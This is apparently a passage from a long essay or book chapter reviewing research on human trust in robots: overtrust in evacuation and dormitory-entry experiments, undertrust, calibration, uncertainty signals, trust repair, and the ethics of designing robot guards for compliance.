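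Reactance, the resistance to pressure that Babel and colleagues measured when a robot demanded to go first, could also have reduced the robot's influence. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966 to explain why pressure can backfire. People can restore a threatened freedom most directly by doing what they have just been told not to do. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to them and the threat is more forceful. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* suggests that men in particular may see an authoritative robot as a threat to their status or autonomy, though the experiment is too small to establish a difference between the sexes.

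Reactance should matter most where refusal is easy. A visitor who has to open her bag to enter a building may feel angry and open it anyway. Someone who can walk past a robot is freer to act on that anger.

### A robot in front of the exit

Siddharth Agrawal and Mary-Anne Williams, of the University of Technology Sydney, tested a robot guard on people who had not signed up for an experiment. They first described the work in *Robot authority and human obedience* (2017) and later published fuller results. On two Sunday afternoons, they placed a PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms, in front of an exit from a building open to the public. The robot partly blocked the door and the button that opened it, but people could still get round. Another exit 30 metres away was unobstructed.

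The robot turned its head to follow the nearest person and said in a low voice, "This exit is closed, please use the other exit." In one condition, it held a small sign saying the exit was closed and kept its arms still. In the other, it had no sign, but if someone kept coming after the first instruction, it spread its arms and raised its body. Its arms opened faster when the person approached faster.

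With speech and a sign, 29 of 37 people (78%) used the other exit, compared with 29 of 48 (60%) with the arm and body movements. Agrawal and Williams had expected the movements to increase obedience.

The difference is 18 percentage points, but it comes from only 85 people. The uncertainty in a difference between two proportions, its standard error, is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

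Here *p*₁ is 0.784 with *n*₁ = 37, and *p*₂ is 0.604 with *n*₂ = 48, which gives a standard error of 0.098. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, runs from about −1 to 37 percentage points. The movements might have reduced obedience by as much as 37 percentage points or made no difference, so these data can't show whether aggression makes people less likely to obey.

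The conditions also differed in ways other than aggression. The sign gave people a second source for the claim that the exit was closed, and it may have looked as if the building's management had put it up. The version with the sign always ran earlier in the day. Even the more aggressive robot was fairly mild. People rated it 2.35 out of 5 for aggression, compared with 1.73 for the one that kept its arms still, and two people said the more aggressive robot looked cute and wasn't intimidating at all.

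Agrawal and Williams also compared people who obeyed the moving robot with people who didn't, using questionnaires from 43 of the 48. Those who disobeyed rated it slightly more aggressive (2.44, compared with 2.28), and Agrawal and Williams suggest reactance as a possible explanation. But the robot spread its arms only at people who had ignored its first instruction, so their disobedience may have caused the aggression they reported, while people who turned away at once would have seen little of it.

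The researchers concluded that trust was more likely than fear to explain why people obeyed. They did not measure trust but inferred it from how people rated the robot. Those who obeyed rated it somewhat more intelligent (3.68 vs. 3.35), slightly more responsible (3.68 vs. 3.58) and safer (2.92 vs. 2.33) than those who didn't. None of these differences was statistically significant. The safety result is also ambiguous, because the published question asks how safe people felt but labels 5 "extremely unsafe". If participants took that label literally, those who obeyed felt less safe, which would count against trust as the explanation.

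People could have obeyed the robot without trusting or fearing it. The other exit was a short walk away, and someone who thought the robot was probably wrong might still have gone there to avoid an awkward moment. Agrawal and Williams had avoided recruiting participants so that people wouldn't obey the robot out of deference to a researcher, but some may have assumed that the building's management had closed the door for a good reason. The researchers expected more people to obey if the robot was known to be a legitimate guard.

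A repeat of the experiment could answer most of these questions. The robot would carry the same sign throughout, and a computer would decide at random, for each person who approached, whether the robot raised its arms with its first instruction. If the true rates were 78% and 60%, researchers would need about 100 people with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On half the days, the sign could also name the building's management, which would show how much of the obedience depended on who seemed to have sent the robot.

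## Overtrust

Agrawal and Williams' robot said an exit was closed. The exit still worked, but most people turned away and used the other one. If they did so because they trusted the robot, they trusted it too much.

Overtrust is trust greater than a robot's reliability or intentions warrant. In the first of its two forms, a person overrates what the robot can do. Xu, a robotics researcher at Georgia Tech, quotes a definition by which people overtrust a robot when they accept a risk because they believe it can do something it can't. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* overtrusted their navigation system in this way. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard suggest in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (2018) that people may assume a robot has knowledge it lacks.

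In the second form of overtrust, a person wrongly assumes that the robot, or whoever sent it, means no harm. The visitor at the office door could make either mistake. She may believe that the robot can tell a knife from a phone charger when it can't, or that the building's owner sent it when a thief did. A good test record should reassure her that the robot can identify objects, but she still wouldn't know who is looking at its pictures.

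Aroyo and colleagues set out a research agenda on the problem in *Overtrusting robots*. They point out that developers have little control over a social robot's surroundings, and that human-like robots invite a kind of trust that a robot arm in a car factory does not.

### Following a faulty robot in a smoky building

The best-known experiment on overtrust is reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and four colleagues. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them there would be an emergency. Each volunteer followed a robot to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. It was a customised Pioneer P3-AT,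 according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016).

The main experiment had 26 participants. For 13 of them, the robot went directly to the conference room. For the other 13, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

Once each participant was in the conference room with the door shut, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving by the door they had come in through, which had exit signs.

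That count leaves out four people. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people started, that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and that two stayed in the room. If the two who stayed count as not following, the result is 26 of 28. The group that had seen the robot go wrong was also small. All 13 of them followed it, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 75%.

The other 16 volunteers took part in exploratory versions. In some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, with six participants, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Most of the six did not leave the way they had come in, and some followed the robot's directions towards the dark room. Wagner (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, combines the results for everyone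 who had seen the robot fail and reports that 27 of 29 "followed or stood by" it. Someone who stood by the robot without following it may have doubted its directions.

Most participants said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. Several said the lit-up sign made the robot seem legitimate. Few had noticed the exit sign, because they were watching the robot. Some dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel at immediate risk. When the researchers asked participants whether following the robot meant they trusted it, 81% said yes. Wagner suspects that they inferred this afterwards from what they had done.

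The researchers thought the robot might have become an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may shift responsibility onto the robot. A commenter on Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* offered a simpler explanation, that the robot stood in for the researcher who had told people to follow it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only some of them involve trust in the robot.

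### When following is reasonable

Following an unreliable robot is a mistake only if a better option is available. The hallway through which participants had entered was full of smoke, and other readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that people learn to avoid smoke in a fire. For someone who hasn't noticed the exit sign and doesn't know the building, following a robot labelled for emergencies may be reasonable. Wagner concedes that participants may not have realised they had a choice.

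A calculation shows how much one failure should matter. Suppose a visitor is as confident in a guide robot as if she had seen it succeed nine times and fail once. She puts its chance of success at 9/10, or 0.90. A second visitor has hardly any idea what to expect, and her confidence is worth one success and one failure, or 0.50. In general, a belief worth *s* successes and *f* failures gives a chance of *s*/(*s* + *f*), and one more failure lowers it to

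*s*/(*s* + *f* + 1)

After both visitors watch the robot fail once, the first puts its chance at 9/11, or 0.82, and the second at 1/3, or 0.33.

Whether the two visitors should follow the robot now depends on the alternative. If each has a 60% chance of finding her own way out, only the first should follow it. If smoke cuts that chance to 25%, both should follow it, even though the second expects it to fail. If a clear exit gives them a 95% chance, neither should follow the robot, and the first shouldn't have followed it even before it failed.

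The first visitor would have to see six failures in a row before she had a better chance on her own, at 60%, than by following the robot. So people who follow a robot after one mistake may be reasoning sensibly from what they first believed. If they overtrust it, their mistake is in that first belief, which in the experiment rested on little more than a sign and a researcher's introduction. Still, it's reasonable to assume that somebody tests emergency robots before installing them. The circling robot also eventually reached the conference room, which a visitor might count as a slow success.

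Participants' trust in the robot is harder to defend in the case of the dark room, because going back the way they came would have been safer. This case is therefore the experiment's best evidence of overtrust, but it included only six participants.

Earlier experiments on a computer screen had very different results. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way out of two virtual mazes and asked before each whether they wanted a robot guide. Self-reported trust was 53% lower among people whose robot had performed badly in the first maze than among those whose robot had performed well.

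The stakes also affected whether people kept using the robot. In one version they could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for getting out quickly, and in another their character would die if they took longer than 30 seconds. After a bad first round, the share who chose the robot fell by 30% in the bonus version and by 50% in the emergency version. Some people in the bonus version kept using a robot they said they no longer trusted, because they thought a poor guide was better than none.

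Real smoke may explain why people followed a faulty robot in the building but often rejected one on the screen. Another possible reason is that people in the maze experiment were asked outright whether they wanted the robot, so they knew they could refuse, while nobody in the smoky hallway was asked. Repeating the building experiment with a robot that asks "Do you want me to show you the way out?" would help tell these explanations apart.

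People also have to notice a failure before it can lower their trust. In pilot tests for the maze study, some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others didn't realize that a robot was stuck against a wall.

### Later evacuation experiments

The closest study to a replication is *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), from Wagner's later group at Penn State. The researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people and report that 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage equals 101 out of 106, so it probably excludes six participants.

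In the experiment described in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), a robot led each participant to a room, and an alarm sounded four minutes after the participant sat down to read. The experiment used an alarm rather than a smoke-filled hallway, so smoke can't be the only reason people follow robots away from the door they know. The procedure included no staged mistake, so it supports the finding that people readily follow a guide robot but doesn't show whether they do so after seeing it fail.

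People are less willing to follow a robot when others are going elsewhere. In simulations described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most participants followed a crowd running to a different exit. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that more people followed the robot against the crowd if it explained its directions. According to *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021), a robot that led people all the way to the exit persuaded more of them than a series of robots each pointing to the next.

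Wagner also cites another group's evacuation experiment, in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot. The rates therefore range from about 12% to 100%, and the highest come from experiments in which a researcher introduced the robot to people who had nobody else to follow. A visitor in a busy lobby would probably look at what other people were doing.

None of these studies put anyone in danger. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains that a staged emergency is hard to make convincing when people know they are in an experiment. Virtual reality can show participants flames, but they still know they can take off the headset.

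### Robots that make mistakes but pay attention

People often do what a faulty robot asks outside emergencies too. In a 2015 experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues, a home robot asked people to do odd things, such as throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flower pot. Robinette and colleagues note that people carried out an odd request even when the robot had made errors. Participants were less willing to do things they couldn't undo, which suggests they considered the consequences.

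A robot's manner can also make up for its mistakes. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched an outdoor area with a robot dog for cubes that would help them decipher a code. For some students the dog found useful cubes, and for others it mostly failed. In each group, the dog paid attention to some students and ignored others. The attentive dog followed the student around, danced when she found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when she found a useless one.

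Each student then solved nine visual puzzles, answering each one after the dog had stood next to its own answer. The dog was wrong on five of the harder puzzles. Among students whose dog had been bad at finding cubes, those with an attentive dog copied more of its wrong answers than those whose dog had ignored them, though the difference was borderline (*p* = 0.05). Students with the attentive but incompetent dog did not differ detectably from those with a competent one. The students' trust ratings showed the same pattern more clearly.

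The dog's happy dance didn't show that it could solve puzzles, so the experiment is good evidence that cues can produce overtrust in a robot's competence. The researchers had even warned the students that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. One student said "it made me feel that I could count on it", while accepting that it wasn't always right. However, the students had little at stake in the puzzles and never learned which answers were wrong.

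Being likable may do less to maintain trust in a robot when more is at stake. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, a review, describes a study in which older adults liked a sociable robot but trusted it much less after it made an error with medication. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, people wearing a robotic grasping device lost trust in it after it made errors, even though they usually avoided dropping anything. By contrast, *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* reports that trust fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after a failure, which surprised the researchers. The effect of a mistake on trust therefore varies, and in some settings a mistake may not lower trust at all.

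### Letting a robot into a locked building

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would trust a robot's intentions without good reason. A small wheeled robot asked people to let it into locked student dormitories at Harvard. A hidden operator controlled the robot and could see through its camera. Signs at the doors warned residents not to let strangers in behind them, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

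The robot said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" In a second version, it carried a box of cookies branded for an invented company, Robot Grub, and added that it was making a delivery. In a third, it stood inside and asked people to let it out. The table shows how many people helped, and its last column gives the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each count.

| Robot's request | Who was asked | Helped | 95% interval |
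|---|---|---|---|
| To enter | Individuals | 3 of 16 (19%) | 7–43% |
| To enter | Groups | 10 of 14 (71%) | 45–88% |
| To enter, posing as a courier | Individuals | 16 of 21 (76%) | 55–89% |
| To enter, posing as a courier | Groups | 8 of 10 (80%) | 49–94% |
| To leave | Individuals | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17–69% |

The samples are small, but the effect of the disguise on individuals is large enough to detect, as is the difference between individuals and groups when the robot had no disguise. Booth and colleagues also conclude that individuals were as likely to let the robot out as in, but there is too little data to support this. The true rate of letting it out could easily be several times the rate of letting it in.

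The study measured both trust and real behaviour, which is rare. Participants rated their trust in autonomous systems from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated with helping at 0.38. Differences in trust therefore went with about 15% of the variation in who helped (the correlation squared). This supports the third step of Inbar and Meyer's claim, that people who trust a robot more cooperate with it more. But participants gave the ratings after deciding whether to help, and those who had just opened the door may have rated their trust higher to match what they had done.

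The disguise increased the share of individuals who helped the robot from 19% to 76%, yet their average trust rating was almost the same whether they met the plain robot (3.10) or the courier (3.06). The disguise may have increased their trust in that particular robot, which the researchers didn't measure, but it did give the robot a purpose. Many people who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, and nobody who met the courier gave that as a reason for helping or refusing.

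In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. People helped in 29 of the other 57 trials. The difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.078), and the interviews may have exaggerated it. According to the paper's main description, interviewers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, and asked people who had refused why they refused. People had more reason to mention a bomb when answering the first question.

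People who open a door for a robot they think might be a bomb aren't showing much trust in its intentions. Booth and colleagues suggest that people left the problem to the security guard in each dormitory. One woman said she helped only to post a video on Snapchat. The researchers counted every successful entry as overtrust, including cases like hers. A stricter count would include only people who believed the robot was harmless, but the published figures don't show how many did.

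It is also unclear whether people are more gullible with robots than with human strangers. Booth and colleagues cite an American aviation report from around 1999, in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Airports and dormitories differ too much for a direct comparison, but the plain robot gained entry far less often than the agents. The fire experiment had no human guide for comparison either. Schneier wanted to know how a robot would compare with a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student.

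Someone who holds the door for a robot may put other people at risk. If the robot had been there to steal or to film, the victims would have been the other residents, who had no say in the decision, whereas a visitor who opens her own bag mostly risks her own privacy.

### Impostor and compromised robots

The Robot Grub courier was an impostor, a robot whose apparent purpose or sender is false. A compromised robot does belong to the company named on its side, but an intruder controls it or receives its data. Booth and colleagues cite demonstrations by security researchers that attackers could take control of household robots and remotely operated surgical robots. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often criminals carry them out.

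Most documented impostor robots in public places were part of experiments, such as Agrawal and Williams' robot at the exit and Bu and colleagues' secretly steered rubbish bins. The researchers meant no harm, but bystanders could not have known that at the time.

An impostor needs only the right cues to exploit intuitive trust. At Harvard, a box, a logo and a sentence about a delivery were enough for people to let a robot in. Someone who stops to think might catch the impostor, for instance by phoning the company. One group at Harvard asked the robot whether it had a swipe card, but let it in when it just repeated its request.

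A compromised robot is harder to detect by reasoning, since the maker, the test record and the owner's permission may all be genuine. The security manager who studied the robot's results before installing it at the office door would have had good reasons to trust it, but they would no longer apply once it was compromised. He could discover the compromise only from evidence about who controls the robot now.

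Most robots that ask for help are probably what they seem, so people are usually right to help them. That also makes the disguise more useful to an impostor. In 2016 a robot courier was odd enough for students to stop and photograph it. Delivery robots are now familiar on American pavements, so an impostor would attract much less attention. But Booth and colleagues think this overtrust may be fragile, and that far fewer people would help if they had heard of a real break-in by a robot.

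### Distrusting a reliable robot

Undertrust, the opposite error, is trusting a robot less than its reliability and intentions warrant. One person interviewed for *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* rejected anything electronic and said a one percent failure rate was unacceptable. Whether that is undertrust depends on how often rescuers would fail without the system. If they would miss a dangerous gas pocket five times in a hundred and the system would miss it once, refusing the system would mean four more misses per hundred.

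The miners have reasons for their doubts. At the Sago mine disaster in 2006, a rescue robot got its tether tangled and lost power within the first 40 feet. Dust and unstable ground stopped another at Crandall Canyon in 2007. Another interviewee reasonably wanted to see trials and check that the results were accurate. Distrust that began with those failures becomes undertrust only if it persists after robots have improved, but miners who refuse to use the robots won't see that they have improved.

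In an evacuation, people can die because they trust a robot too little. People tend to leave by the door they came in, even when another exit is nearer. In *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner links this habit to the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people, many of them at choke points. A robot directing people to a clear exit at the back could have saved some of them, but only if they had followed it away from the crowd.

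Blind obedience would be no safer. Wagner recounts that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, people were told over the loudspeakers to go back to their desks. Someone who hears a robot give an unexpected instruction in a fire has to decide whether it is safe to follow, and she can't tell from the robot's voice or appearance.

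## Matching trust to reliability in a single encounter

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable a robot is at the task at hand. The security manager who relies on the door robot for handbags but not suitcases has calibrated trust if the robot is worse at suitcases.

Lee and See add two related qualities, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of reliability. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) illustrate poor resolution with someone who trusts a robot equally whether its grasps succeed 60% or 90% of the time. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right function at the right moment. For example, someone who has seen a robot grip a cup well shouldn't assume it will also hand the cup over safely.

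According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), automation researchers consider trust calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By this standard, a visitor who trusts a reliable robot because of its calm voice doesn't have calibrated trust, since she would trust an unreliable robot with the same voice just as much. Researchers can test for calibration by varying a robot's reliability and measuring whether people rely on it more when it is more reliable.

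### Why one meeting teaches so little

People usually calibrate their trust through repeated use. Drivers of partly automated cars, for example, learn what the cars can't do by watching them fail in the first few drives. Pagliarani and colleagues would prefer to give new owners structured first sessions that show a robot's limits. But not everyone who walks up to a building's door can be given such a session.

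A visitor can learn little about a guard robot's reliability by watching it in a single encounter. Suppose half of all guard robots judge 90% of bags correctly and the other half judge 60% correctly. A good robot is 1.5 times as likely as a poor one to judge a given bag correctly (0.9/0.6), so seeing one correct judgement raises the chance that she is facing a good robot only from 50% to 60%. Ten correct judgements in a row would raise it to about 98%. But she would also have to know that the judgements were correct, and if the robot misses a knife, she probably won't find out.

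The same reasoning applies to any cue:

odds of a good robot after the cue = odds before × (chance that a good robot gives the cue / chance that a poor robot gives it)

If good and poor robots are equally likely to have a calm voice, the fraction is 1, and the voice shouldn't change her mind. Trusting the robot more because of its voice wouldn't make her trust more accurate.

A person meeting a robot for the first time can get some evidence of its reliability by comparing what it says with what she sees. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, people rated their trust in a robot's threat assessments at about 4 out of 5 on average when the visible danger matched the assessment, and about 2.5 when it didn't. She can't make this comparison when the robot reports something out of sight, such as a fire on another floor.

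### Showing uncertainty

A robot that shows when it is unsure could help people decide when to rely on it. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, researchers on a university campus in Sydney stopped a robot resembling a delivery robot in front of a puddle with leaves in it. A pair of lenses flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a request for help and a picture with the puzzling object highlighted. Most of the 17 people who commented on trust afterwards said they trusted the robot more, and one said they trusted it less.

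Their trust was higher, but there is little reason to think it was more accurate. Some took the request for help as a sign of intelligence, and one said the robot "has the ability of independent thinking". Five thought the request was part of the robot's training. In fact, one researcher drove the robot with a gamepad and another chose the replies on its screen. Only three linked their greater trust to having a part in the process, and they did have at least some part in it, since the robot waited for their answer.

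The 17 were also unusual because they stopped. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people walked past in 15.5 hours, and people helped the robot only 29 times. Of 21 people who noticed the robot but moved on, nine hadn't realised that it needed help. Some had mistaken its waving flag for a greeting or its beep for a warning to keep clear. Hesitation, the most studied signal according to *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), could be just as ambiguous. A robot guard that pauses over a bag may be unsure about an object or waiting for its network connection.

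A signal makes trust more accurate only if it appears when the robot is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a robot guard shows a green lamp for 80% of bags, which it judges correctly 95% of the time, and an amber lamp for the rest, which it judges correctly 60% of the time. Overall, it is right about 88% of the time. The lamp doesn't make the robot more accurate, but a visitor can use it to decide when to ask for a human to check. If the lamp turned amber at random, it wouldn't help her decide, although she might still like the robot for seeming modest.

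People can use simple signals of this kind. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the brightness of a display indicated how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. But a bystander would have to know what the signal meant. Pagliarani and colleagues propose standard signals for what robots can and can't do, like traffic signals, so that people could apply what they learned from one robot to the next. This seems the most promising idea for single encounters, because a visitor who has never met a particular robot could have seen the same signal on many others. It would work only if makers couldn't set a robot to signal high reliability regardless of how it performed.

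*Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) found, as its title indicates, that people were more willing to help a robot that stated its limitations. People may believe such a statement more readily than a boast because it seems to go against the maker's interests. But if makers learn that stating limitations gets their robots more help, they have a reason to have their robots do it whether or not the statements are true.

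### Stating reliability and intentions

In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Lyons and colleagues varied a robot guard's reliability and its stated social intent. Their 320 participants watched a video much like the one Gallimore and colleagues used, in which a robot checks three visitors' credentials and uses a non-lethal device on one of them. Each participant saw one of eight combinations of two reliability levels and four stated intents.

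The robot's reliability affected both how trustworthy people judged it to be and their willingness to be vulnerable to it, which is how Mayer and colleagues define trust. Its stated intent affected only the judgements of trustworthiness. Viewers may have thought better of a robot with kind intentions without becoming more willing to be vulnerable to it.

A later experiment did find an effect on trust. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022), Lyons, Jessup and Vo asked 340 people about a security robot, varying its stated intent and its authority to make decisions. People trusted it more when its stated intent was benevolent than when it was to protect itself. Intent seemed to matter most when the robot could choose whether to act on it, which makes sense because a robot that only follows fixed rules will do much the same thing whatever its intentions. In both experiments,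 people were more favourable to using the robot in military settings than in public ones.

The finding on reliability is the better evidence of calibration, because people's trust changed with the robot's reliability when the researchers varied it. But a visitor at a door may have only the robot's own statements to judge its reliability by, and these can be false, since an inaccurate robot can still claim to be accurate and a thief's robot can claim to care about her safety.

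People may also prefer an assurance that promises too much. When Weerawardhana and colleagues had people rate a robot's assurances online, the one with the highest average rating for the fire scenario said that going to the assembly point guarantees safety (3.92 out of 6). A statistic about how often going there helps scored 3.44. The gap is small, but no robot can honestly guarantee anyone's safety in a fire. In another of the group's studies, some participants asked to know when the robot had failed before or been hacked, which would be more useful.

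### Apologies and explanations

After a mistake, a robot can apologise, promise to do better, deny responsibility or explain what happened. These attempts at trust repair don't work reliably. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, described the evidence on apologies, denials and promises as mixed. Esterwood later combined 22 studies that compared repair with no repair, and Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies don't always work. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures, people trusted a robot significantly less when it broke a promise than when it gave a general apology.

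An apology alone doesn't make a robot more reliable, so there is no obvious reason for trust to recover. An explanation can give people a reason to trust the robot again. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes a message explaining that a wrong delivery was caused by a smudged camera lens, which a member of staff has since cleaned. If that is true, the mistake is weak evidence about how the next delivery will go. Someone who hears only "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again" has no way to judge whether the robot will repeat the mistake.

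The explanation that restores the most trust may not be the true one. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions. Blaming external factors repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found a similar pattern after a human or robot partner led people into a hazard. People's views of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered when it said it had failed to detect the threat, but only their view of its ability recovered when it said it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

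The participants' reaction was reasonable, because a partner that knowingly risks someone's safety may do so again. Calibrated trust would recover only partly in that case. A designer who wanted only to restore trust would have the robot report a sensor error every time, even when there wasn't one.

*When Robots Say No* also cites a simulated emergency in which the number of people who followed a robot out of a building depended on when it tried to repair their trust, even though the timing had no bearing on whether the robot could find the way out.

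For most bystanders, trust repair comes too late. If the robot guard misses a knife, the visitor has left by the time anyone notices. Repair matters more for mistakes made in front of her, such as when the robot takes her phone charger for a weapon and then has to ask for her bag again.

### Notices, guarantors and credentials

People can learn about a robot before they meet it. Weerawardhana and colleagues recommend putting up signs wherever people may meet a robot, including outdoors. A sign on the wall or an email from the building's owner is better evidence that a robot is genuine than anything the robot says, because an impostor would find it harder to fake. If 60% of genuine guard robots work in buildings that announce them, and 5% of impostors put up a convincing announcement, a visitor who finds an announcement should multiply her odds that the robot is genuine by 12.

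A sign that the robot itself carries is much weaker evidence. Most people obeyed the false sign that Agrawal and Williams' robot held in front of the exit. People don't always act on genuine notices either. Most of those who met the robot courier at Harvard let it in despite the warning signs.

In *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) draw on 42 years of combined experience and interviews with six other researchers to advise teams on informing people. Teams should get approval from whoever runs the site, tell the public about the robot before it arrives, and keep answering questions while it is there. They should check that data protection signs are visible and move them if they aren't. People also need a way to contact the researchers, for example to have their data removed. Handlers should be ready to answer the question "What is the robot doing?",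 and the team should tell the public about the results afterwards.

Much of this would make bystanders' trust more accurate, particularly about a robot's purpose and who receives its data. But Liang and colleagues wrote the checklist to help researchers run studies and didn't test its effect on trust. Prepared answers also have to be true, but one expert they interviewed wanted to add a cover story for explaining eye tracking to the public.

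Whether staff are present also matters. In the Sydney study, some passers-by looked around for the person in charge, and five of those who moved on felt that the robot was someone else's property and not theirs to interact with. A member of staff nearby could quickly settle such doubts, but people might then be trusting the member of staff rather than the robot.

Naming a guarantor can make people more willing to comply, but it makes their trust more accurate only if the name is genuine and the guarantor has checked the robot. A fire marshal's name on an evacuation robot is much more informative if the marshal has tested its routes than if they only accepted its delivery.

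A credential lets people check the name. Weerawardhana and colleagues suggest labels that connect people with the human responsible for the robot, but they didn't test them. The visitor would need to check the credential through a separate source, such as a list of the building's robots at the reception desk, because a code printed on an impostor robot could lead to a fake website. A valid credential would show who owned the robot, but not how well it detects knives or whether an intruder has taken control of it. She would also need time to check while people wait behind her.

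### The argument against designing for intuitive trust

If Inbar and Meyer are right that intuitive trust makes people cooperate, designers have a reason to produce it. The case against doing so has three premises:

1. Some cues make people comply more, whatever the robot's reliability.
2. Influencing people through such cues bypasses their judgement about whether they should comply.
3. People should not be led to accept orders in a way that bypasses their judgement.

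Designers should therefore not use these cues to make people obey robots.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Lee and See cite an experiment in which more urgent warnings increased compliance even when many of the warnings were false alarms. Pagliarani and colleagues say that cuteness makes robot faces seem more trustworthy, and they call trust gained through such first impressions "borrowed, not earned". They note that other researchers already describe the use of cuteness in home robots as a dark pattern, meaning a design that manipulates people's behaviour.

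The second premise holds for some quick reactions but not all. A driver who brakes at a red light doesn't weigh reasons, but her reaction is well founded because the light reliably shows when she should stop. An amber lamp on a guard robot could work the same way. So the argument counts against cues unrelated to reliability, but it doesn't rule out designs that people can trust both intuitively and accurately.

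One reply is that a robot owes a visitor courtesy whether or not it makes her more likely to open her bag. We don't expect human guards to be rude so that the public can judge them more objectively. This is a strong defence of "Hello" but a weaker one of "Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?", which suggests a choice she doesn't have. A guard could be both polite and accurate by saying, "Hello. I have to check bags here. If you'd rather a person did it, please go to the desk." A designer who wants to be courteous would keep that wording even if fewer people complied.

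Another reply is that every design gives some impression. A robot must have some height, shape and voice, and even a plain metal box would affect how people respond. Designers therefore can't be expected to avoid influencing people at all. But having to choose a voice doesn't justify choosing the one that gets the most compliance. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and Pagliarani and colleagues would match a robot's appearance to its role and abilities. On that approach, a robot guard that is poor at searching bags shouldn't look like an expert.

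The objection is strongest when a robot gives orders, when obeying puts the person at risk, and when the robot's owner gains from the person's obedience. It is weaker when a delivery robot cheerfully asks someone to step aside, though even small favours can raise concerns. The Sydney researchers added the waving flag and the beep because so few people were helping, then worried that such nudges could become manipulative. They also pointed out that companies could use these nudges to get free labour from the public.

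Trust is hardest to match to reliability in an emergency. Weerawardhana and colleagues, who acknowledge that designing for compliance raises ethical dilemmas, suggest that in a fire it may be expedient to pressure people so that they feel they have no choice. Suppose that making a robot more forceful persuades 25 more people to follow it, 80% of whom would have found a safe route on their own. If the robot is right 99% of the time, the pressure gets about five more people to safety on average. If it is right 60% of the time, five fewer get out safely. Anyone building such a robot therefore needs strong evidence that it is reliable, because the people following it will have no chance to check.

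## Robots as guards and police

A pedestrian can ignore a delivery robot without consequence, but refusing a robot guard can keep someone out of a building, and ignoring a police robot may bring an officer who can make an arrest. People therefore have reasons to obey these robots whether or not they trust them. Research on human police suggests that people also obey authorities because they think they are fair.

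### Why people obey the police

Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, argue that the perceived legitimacy of the police, or people's belief that the police have the right to give orders, is at least as good a predictor as fear of punishment of whether people obey the law and cooperate with officers. They accept that deterrence works to some extent, but the research they review usually found a small effect, which depended more on how certain punishment was than on how severe it was.

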